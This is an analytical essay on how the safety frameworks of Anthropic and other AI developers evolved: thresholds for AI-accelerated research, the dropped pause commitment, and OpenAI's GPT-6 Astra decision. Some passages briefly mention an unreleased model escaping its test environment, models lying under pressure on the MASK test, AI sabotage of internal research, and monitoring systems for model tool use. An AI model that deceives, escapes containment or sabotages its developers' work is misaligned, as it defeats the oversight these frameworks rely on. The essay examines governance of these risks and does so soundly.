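Anthropic still had to decide what to compare the rate with. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was 10 points a year on some index, but new ideas are now harder to find and people working without AI would manage only 5. If progress continues at 10, AI has doubled what people would manage without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided in v3.4 that this would not count. Progress must be both twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, which here means 20 points a year. AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

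Anthropic wanted the threshold to catch the beginning of rapid "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It admitted in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

It also gave a new example in which computing power grows threefold in a year, algorithms become three times as efficient, and the two gains multiply.

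3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gains multiply again.

9 × 9 = 81

Progress at twice the usual rate would therefore be a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold, in a year. In v2.0, Anthropic had used the same idea to reach a figure of about 1,000, roughly twelve times as high, because it assumed faster growth in computing power and also counted improvements made after training.

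The 81-fold figure only illustrates the threshold, whereas the 1,000-fold figure was part of it. If Anthropic revises its estimate of normal progress, it can recalculate the 81-fold figure without amending the policy. A threshold defined as a multiple of normal progress should therefore last longer than one set at a fixed quantity. But outsiders can't check such a threshold until they agree with Anthropic about what normal progress is.

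### The threshold in use

Anthropic soon applied the latest definition. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, just below the 81-fold threshold.

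METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private evidence, compared METR's public findings with the wording of v3.4 and concluded instead that Anthropic was past the threshold.

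On November 10, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

Specifying a factor of two narrowed the disagreement. If the policy had referred only to "dramatic acceleration", people would have had to argue about what counted as dramatic before they looked at any data. Estimating the factor still required judgment, and outsiders could check little of that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

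The loose phrase "observe or expect" in the definition helped Anthropic declare the threshold met before its current models had clearly crossed it. The threshold applies if the company either observes a doubling or expects one, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for test results, which arrive only after the research behind a model is finished. Flexible wording also gives a company room to be lenient.

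The declaration had less drastic consequences than crossing a threshold would have had under v1.0. At this stage Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and carry out ambitious security research. It must also obtain a full outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report on such models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that by December 1 the company had postponed the first stage of the model's training from November to January. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. The policy requires delays only in some scenarios that depend on what competitors do, so this delay is not clear evidence that the threshold's wording constrained the company.

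### Two changes before ASL-3

The changes of spring 2025 are harder to defend, because Anthropic made both shortly before the clauses would have mattered.

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic announced in the v2.1 changelog that it was dropping its promise to define ASL-4 and its tests before training an ASL-3 model, which it had already weakened in v2.0. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be near a dangerous level in biology and far from one in AI research, so it was unclear what the next level was.

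This was a flaw in the original scheme, but Anthropic could have fixed it without giving up the deadline. It could have promised to define the next threshold for each danger before a model reached the current one. It had already partly done so, since v2.1 contained higher thresholds for weapons and AI research, but it no longer promised to have the tests ready.

The other change came on May 14, when Anthropic amended a footnote about who might steal a model's weights. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version, v2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

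Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that these insiders added little to the danger. The weapons threat it had in mind was many people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For AI research, the main worry was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

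One weakness in the argument about weapons is that an employee who stole the weights could sell or publish them, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic would presumably reply that this is unlikely, but it published no estimate of the likelihood. The argument also doesn't seem to depend on anything learned in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the change months earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute, and he doubted that the change was minor. A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic was settling the disagreement among staff that Karnofsky later described. Both explanations can be true, since Anthropic may have corrected an ambiguous rule when doing so was most convenient.

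Greenblatt could make this argument because the clause was exact enough for him to compare two lists of excluded attackers and two dates about a week apart.

### ASL-3 was built and ASL-4 was not

Anthropic had planned its ASL-3 safeguards in some detail long before it needed them. The October 2024 plan for preventing misuse had four layers: controls on who could use which model version, filters that checked prompts and answers as they appeared, slower monitoring for what the filters missed, and a process for finding and repairing jailbreaks quickly. In v3.4, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" a very similar set of protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones, access controls, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find weaknesses) and regular attacks by its own testers.

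Precise commitments did not always keep safeguards working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months, and it raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Although Anthropic had made a specific promise about its filters, which are among the easier safeguards to test, the gap went unnoticed until somebody checked.

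The safeguards above ASL-3 were still largely undefined when Anthropic abandoned them as commitments in v3.0, although it had added some detail in v2.1. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt protections of this kind, such as security roughly at level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies. Anthropic's own plan for models that could help create new biological weapons is more modest. It will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the threats.

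So the detailed safeguards survived and the vague ones disappeared. If the case against precision were right, we would expect the opposite. Anthropic explains in an appendix to v3.4 that listing controls for future levels had proved "overly rigid". That criticism is fair for the ASL-3 list in v1.0, but it can't explain what happened to ASL-4, because Anthropic never wrote a complete list for it.

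The detail may not be why the ASL-3 safeguards lasted. Companies find it easier to describe safeguards they already know how to build, so Anthropic may have described these in detail because they were feasible. The most detailed ASL-3 plan was also non-binding. Anthropic could have dropped any of its four layers without amending the policy, but it built something close to the plan anyway.

Feasibility can change quickly too. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which cut sensitive computers off from the internet, would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). These steps are still well short of the security it recommends to the industry, but a firm requirement based on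 the May assessment would have been too pessimistic by October.

### Dated goals that Anthropic can change

Since February 2026, Anthropic has put many of its most specific promises in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It must maintain the roadmap but may revise the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build a system by January 1, 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. It tested the system on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system did better than the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking a day or two per attempt instead of weeks or months. The policy also lists this goal among the company's plans for the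 AI research threshold, and the system was ready five weeks before Anthropic declared that threshold met.

Other goals also changed. Anthropic moved the deadline for one stage of its work on extreme security from May to September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It then judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it had put little work into physical security. It retired another goal, which included regularly checking training data against its published principles for Claude, after the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

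Here Anthropic combined exact wording with freedom to revise, and it met several targets on time or early. It chose goals it thought achievable and graded the results itself, but outsiders can see the original date, the new date and the stated reason for each change.

### Cost, distance and pressure

In several of these cases, how hard a promise was to keep explains its fate better than how precisely it was worded. The requirement for board approval was precise and easy to meet, and it stayed. The commitment to protect against insiders was fairly precise but hard to meet, and Anthropic loosened it. The threshold for known weapons was vague, but Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 safeguards it triggered, and the threshold stayed. ASL-4 was vague and might have required a long pause, and Anthropic abandoned it.

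The autonomy pass mark may fit the same pattern. In October 2024, a model that reached it would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic did not activate for another seven months. The sixfold buffer does not fit, because Anthropic could not have made it measurable by spending more money.

Promises about distant models also had longer to go wrong than promises about the next release. Over the same period, Anthropic grew into a much larger company, with more competitors and more revenue at stake. All of these pressures increased together, so the dates can't show which one led to a particular change.

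The nine versions are also far from independent, because the same company wrote them all, each team started from the previous text, and many of the changes came from a single rewrite by Karnofsky. Anthropic itself supplied most of the explanations for the changes. Some precise clauses lasted and some vague ones didn't, which is enough to disprove a simple rule in either direction. But the record can't show how often either happens, or whether Anthropic would have kept ASL-4 if it had defined that level's safeguards precisely in 2023 and learned sooner how burdensome they would be.

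## Was Anthropic's pause commitment dropped because it was too precise?

ASL-4 mattered because Anthropic had promised to stop building stronger models if it reached that level without the right safeguards. This pause commitment was the best-known sentence in the policy, printed in bold on the second page of v1.0. In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of a framework the company was "unilaterally adopting". Anthropic removed the commitment from the policy in February 2026.

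### A clear duty with missing contents

In v1.0, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements of the relevant level. Scaling included better algorithms, so Anthropic couldn't avoid a pause by making its models stronger without more computing power. If a test showed that a model was close to the next level, Anthropic had to pause training until it had defined that level and put the required security measures in place. Existing customers would keep their models, so a pause would have hurt future products more than current sales.

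Anthropic set no limit on how long a pause could last, and warned that meeting the higher levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs". Its rough sketch of ASL-4 included security that would make theft prohibitively costly for a government, even one with help from many of the company's employees. Anthropic thought this would probably need "multiple years of advance planning". If a model had reached ASL-4 before the work was finished, Anthropic might have had to pause for years.

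But Anthropic had not decided what would count as ASL-4 or which measures would end the pause. Mowshowitz reprints an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the bold sentence. Hubinger was right that the duty to pause was clear, and for ASL-3 the policy also included a pass mark and a list of measures, but the critic was right about the levels above ASL-3.

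In v2.0, Anthropic loosened much of the policy but made one part of the pause rule more exact. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company didn't have it, Anthropic would not train another model with the same or more effective compute. It would monitor models during training and stop training any that reached that level. The rule was also narrower than before, because training could continue while safeguards against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security in May 2025, which satisfied the more exact part of the rule.

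The general promise remained in v2.2, where Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave no number for "acceptable", and it had left most of the safeguards above ASL-3 undefined. So the vague part of the pause commitment was most of what could still have stopped Anthropic in 2026.

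### How competitors came into it

In 2023, Anthropic measured the danger of misuse against search engines and textbooks. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from that comparison because including them could start a "race to the bottom". Except in the extreme emergency described earlier, another company's model posing a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do the same.

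The wider escape clause of October 2024 partly reversed this by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious risk. Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Still, the company had to pause unless it invoked the clause, and invoking it meant publicly acknowledging the danger.

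Anthropic reversed that default in v3.0. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match that level. Now it starts from a lower level and adds stronger protection if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose Anthropic is about to reach a dangerous capability and one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic could probably continue under either version, but only v2.0 would require it to claim an exception, because v3.0 gives it no duty to stop.

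### What replaced the pause

In v3.0, Anthropic set out its own plans beside far more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can dramatically speed up AI research, it thinks every developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing them won't make anyone, including a leading government's agents, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also thinks developers should restrict what their own chief executives can do with the models. Anthropic promises to promote these standards but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

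Anthropic's own plans include the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it may revise. On April 2, five weeks after v3.0 took effect, it reported achieving two of them. It had launched its planned research projects on extreme security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were specific, but starting a research project demands much less than stopping work until the research succeeds.

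Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, and explain whether the benefits of continuing justify the danger. If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because its contribution is small, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, instead of just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

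This procedure is more detailed than the old escape clause, which did not require a separate vote by the trust. But a finding of high risk in a report does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract less attention than a pause would have.

Anthropic kept a commitment to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model it calls "highly capable". The working test for "highly capable" is the AI research threshold described earlier. Anthropic doesn't list the situations in which it may continue, but they follow from its conditions for delay.

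| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Yes, until its overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
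| One of them is close and has weak safeguards | No |
| The evidence about them is unclear | Probably not, though it promises to use its best judgment |

A single careless competitor therefore removes the duty to delay, even if all the others are careful. When Anthropic is ahead, it has to delay only if it also has clear evidence that nobody will catch up soon. A separate clause requires Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but that effort need not include a delay.

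Outsiders can't easily tell whether either condition for a delay applies, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about unreleased models at other companies.

### Is the collective-action argument about precision?

Anthropic says it made the change mainly because of a collective-action problem, in which companies acting separately can produce a result that is worse for everyone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit".

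Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if every leading developer continues and 3 percent if they all pause. Anthropic's argument depends on what happens if it pauses alone. If the chance falls to 9 percent, the pause makes the world slightly safer but greatly harms the company. If it rises to 11 percent because less careful companies take the lead, the pause makes the world more dangerous.

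These figures are invented, and Anthropic offered none of its own in v3.0. It wrote that pausing alone "could" make the world less safe, and that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic repeated both points in v3.4, published in July. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made a similar point, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

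Rewording the pause commitment would not change any of the percentages in the example. If Anthropic kept its word, a vague promise to stop "when the danger becomes serious" could burden it as much as a promise to stop when a model scored 60 on a test. The collective-action argument is an objection to strict commitments, and to one company accepting a burden that others avoid.

Specificity matters more to Anthropic's other reasons. In its explanation of v3.0, Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and test results too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The ambiguity is a problem of too little precision rather than too much. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public warning, but it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed one.

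Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, blamed precision more directly. He said that exact if-then commitments had not worked well, partly because it was extremely hard to choose sensible thresholds years in advance. But he also said the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". He said none of them made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that the company expected to amend, or what would happen if it broke one. Both criticisms can be right, because the company had tried to define exactly when a model became dangerous but left unclear how firmly it was promising to respond.

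Anthropic also argued that the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited, for example, RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower. SL4 may also be out of reach for a company that wants to keep developing models quickly, as Karnofsky believed, but RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't establish that.

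If collective action is the problem, more exact promises might even help. A company could offer to stop training its largest models for six months if four named competitors did the same and let the same auditors inspect their data centres. The competitors would know what they were accepting or refusing. Anthropic describes its conditions as "necessarily high-level and limited", because it will often know too little about what others are doing. Karnofsky doubted that the race should be seen as a coordination problem, since he believed some companies near the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

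The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, which makes its motives hard to judge. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described the removal as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their commitments as profit incentives grow. A company that sincerely believed it couldn't act alone would have a strong reason to campaign for rules that bound everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing some campaigning but less than its argument warranted, though they acknowledged that the political environment made this difficult.

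### Did Anthropic break a promise?

According to extracts quoted by Mowshowitz, TIME reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". TIME also said the old policy had "categorically barred" the company from training models above a certain level without adequate safeguards, which was an overstatement because the escape clause allowed an exception. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not making a U-turn, but that is hard to accept as a description of the text, which went from a general duty to pause, with an exception, to a duty that applies only in particular situations.

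The critics also had evidence from outside the policy's text. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told him to hold Anthropic accountable to it. He said they had never described it as conditional on other companies adopting similar policies. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure. She said the change broke "a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when choosing careers.

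Karnofsky replied that he would always have expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the claims about reliance, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans because of those promises. His earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and presented these policies mainly as a route to regulation. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky's private comments to him had been consistent, but his complaint was about what other employees had said.

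Thomas largely supported that complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they should have, and that the policy had played some role in recruiting people concerned about safety. He also recalled that staff had wide access to discussions of something like v3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published v2.1 and v2.2 after that. Anthropic had not necessarily decided on the change by then, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved v3.0 only "very recently". But people who joined or supported the company in 2025 had no public notice that it might drop the pause.

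Hubinger defended his old reply, saying he had described where the lines were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He also said that people should now have less confidence in this kind of policy, because its original purpose depended on governments turning it into regulation. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a stated condition if it can change the condition at any time. In his view, the policy left out the condition that mattered most, which was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea when the time came.

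Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise no matter what. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but thought the company should still be accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz welcomed the early admission, which he thought was more honest than waiting until the commitment became inconvenient. But he expected the broken promise to make it harder for people to trust Anthropic and for companies and governments to coordinate.

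Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern with TIME. He feared that without a threshold that could force a temporary halt, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. This is a good argument for keeping some exact thresholds, even if crossing them triggers a less drastic response than a pause, such as an immediate public report and a board vote.

### Why GovAI's researchers changed their minds

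Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about v3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic seemed more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks once it had dropped the pause commitment. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which might mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause when necessary, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its decisions.

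That choice is easier to defend if the pause was never going to happen. But v3.0 doesn't remove the temptation they identified, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that doing so adds little to the existing risk. The vote by the board and the trust is a useful check. Williams and Freund also wanted more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability level. These would be exact and fairly easy to carry out, and Anthropic couldn't use one careless competitor as an excuse to break them.

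They warned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also noted that Anthropic still chooses its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Would clearer exceptions have preserved trust?

Mowshowitz thought that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. In 2023, Anthropic might have written: "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind, unless a competitor without equivalent safeguards is within a year of building a similar model. The board may change this rule at any time." Readers would have understood that the promise was conditional, and employees would have had a harder time presenting it as unconditional.

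The October 2024 escape clause came close to that wording, but many people still believed the pause was binding. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and left it out of the changelog, and the policy's opening summary still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. A clear exception does little for trust if few people read it and the company's staff describe the policy without mentioning it.

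An exception for careless competitors would not alone have covered the February 2026 change either because, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic wanted to remove the general duty to pause before that duty applied. To avoid the charge of breaking a promise, it would have needed to make the whole commitment conditional from the start or say prominently that it might withdraw the commitment.

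Such a policy would probably have earned Anthropic less credit in 2023. It might also have put less pressure on staff to finish the ASL-3 safeguards, although Karnofsky believed the pressure came mainly from having a publicly declared goal. Anthropic would never have gained some of the trust it lost in 2026 if it had described its policy more accurately.

The argument over wording continued after v3.0 came out. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on the risks of certain internal models, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which at least makes clear that the promise lasts only as long as the policy does. Mowshowitz still preferred "intending", but promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company.

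## Do other developers' frameworks support either view?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had to decide whether to honor it. OpenAI made a similar promise and did face that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model it rates "Critical" until it has specified suitable safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI gave that rating for the first time, to GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's skill at hacking.

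The frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are smaller tests of the same argument. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and rewrote it in February and September 2025. xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a draft Risk Management Framework in February 2025 and a full version that August. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

| Framework | A threshold | A test | A response |
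|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" in cybersecurity: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Automated evaluations with preset "indicative thresholds", then expert "deep dives" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" in cybersecurity: enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | "Early warning" evaluations, with an alert set below the level | A safety case that the company's reviewers must accept before release |
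| xAI, August 2025 | Dishonesty, as a sign of possible loss of control | MASK, a public test of lying under pressure | Deploy the model only if it lies in fewer than half of cases |
| Meta, February 2025 | An automated break-in to a corporate network with best-practice protection | Expert exercises based on that attack | Stop development if the model would uniquely make the attack possible and Meta can't reduce the risk |

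### xAI's pass marks

xAI wrote the most exact release rules of the four. A model had to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, in which researchers pressure a model to say something it doesn't believe. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", such as requests for help in making a biological weapon.

Anyone who can run MASK can check the first rule, but it is unclear what danger the rule prevents. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. xAI treated the score as evidence about loss of control, though lying in a staged conversation is very different from sabotaging a developer's work or resisting shutdown.

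xAI reported dishonesty rates of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 49 percent for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode. Both models met the rule. The newer one did worse than the older one, but the rule gave xAI no reason to hold it back. These two results don't establish that xAI kept to the limit for every model. Grok 4 was also on sale already when xAI published the limit, so the company probably knew that its main product would pass.

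The rule on restricted queries sounds stricter, but that depends on how hard the testers try to get an answer. Suppose each disguised request has a 5 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 14 attempts works is:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

A patient attacker would therefore probably get an answer within 14 tries, unless a filter or an account ban stopped them first.

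xAI's rules became more exact over time, which is what Papadatos of SaferAI had expected of Anthropic's. In the February 2025 draft, xAI had offered benchmarks mostly as examples and promised an updated version within three months. It took six. The missed deadline was easy for outsiders to spot, but missing it cost xAI little more than some criticism.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's most precise early promise was about how often it would test its models. In 2024, it aimed to evaluate them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In February 2025, it replaced those figures with an intention to test "regularly". It highlighted three other changes at the time: advice on security levels, a more consistent procedure for applying safeguards, and an approach to models that deceive their developers.

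Google DeepMind's testing schedule lasted less than nine months. This fits the view that precise clauses go out of date early, as does Anthropic's loosening of its own interval after thirteen months. But Google DeepMind did not show that the old interval was mistaken. It may have been a poor fit for models gaining new abilities from extra training, or just inconvenient.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's early warning level for cyberattacks in 2025, the company said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on the market. This was a reasonable response to an early warning, but it required little sacrifice from the company.

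Meta described its thresholds as outcomes rather than scores. It gives a quite specific example, an attack on a fully patched network that requires more than a password to log in. Meta's response would be to stop development, which is as severe as anything Anthropic promised. But the model must "uniquely" enable the attack. If a criminal could do the same thing with a competitor's model, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the definition. Anthropic and OpenAI put their exceptions for careless competitors in separate clauses with conditions attached, while the word "uniquely" could give Meta much the same exception within the definition itself.

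### How OpenAI revised its framework

OpenAI published its first framework as a beta version in December 2023. Under this framework, OpenAI scored each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the two lower levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work, and moved persuasion out of the framework. It also replaced the scores it assigned after safeguards with a duty to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase meant in practice.

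Critics on the forum LessWrong were less impressed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defended the lower levels because they had helped people compare models on a scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the sections on safeguards generally didn't state how much assurance OpenAI needed, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". It also noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

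The old rule was worded more precisely, but OpenAI decided each score itself, so if it wanted to release a "high" model, it could have persuaded itself that the safeguards lowered the score to "medium". The definition of Critical cybersecurity capability, by contrast, hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

OpenAI did add a number for AI research. A model becomes Critical in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace, so OpenAI's is much harder to reach. In OpenAI's example, a generation would take four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company could produce about three new generations before a model counted as Critical by this measure. The superhuman scientist criterion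 might be met sooner, but it has no number.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the level below Critical. OpenAI relied on the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the framework's table of thresholds, that phrase appears in the column that describes the danger but not in the neighbouring column, which lists the safeguards.

### What a Critical rating required

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

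OpenAI must then halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard when it wrote this in April 2025. Taken literally, this wording lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards and controls, even if nobody has built them. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written specification alone would not be enough.

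OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical. It also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a Critical model without comparable ones. This exception had more conditions than Anthropic's. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

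### What OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already under pressure when it received the results of its Astra tests. It had stopped some of its training work after the July attack on Hugging Face, although Astra had no part in that attack.

| 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and pauses internal work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
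| August 18 | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarts a large training run |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after staff reached that conclusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

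OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which is weaker than a halt. A strict reader of the clause could say that OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had finished the new standard. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that it allowed only work that already met its new rules. The framework doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify whether a halt covers testing, small experiments or work on safeguards.

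OpenAI kept its threshold where it was, and in September it quoted the same two routes to Critical that it had published in 2025. It also did not justify the release by pointing to another company's carelessness. But it did not complete the update it had expected to make first. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still spoke of going "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to "evolve" it. On a fairly generous reading, then, OpenAI mostly complied, but it wrote the missing safety standard while the model was waiting for release.

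The new rules covered isolation from the internet, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model did with tools. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of an important security boundary, it would page staff, who were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Before staff could use a model internally, it also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

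These rules were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and reported that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays."

The framework's role in this is harder to judge. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the training pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment, and OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools because of the August 7 finding, and cited the same finding when it applied its strictest security rules to Astra. Those two measures are the best evidence that a named level in a published framework changed what OpenAI did.

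### Was Astra clearly over the line?

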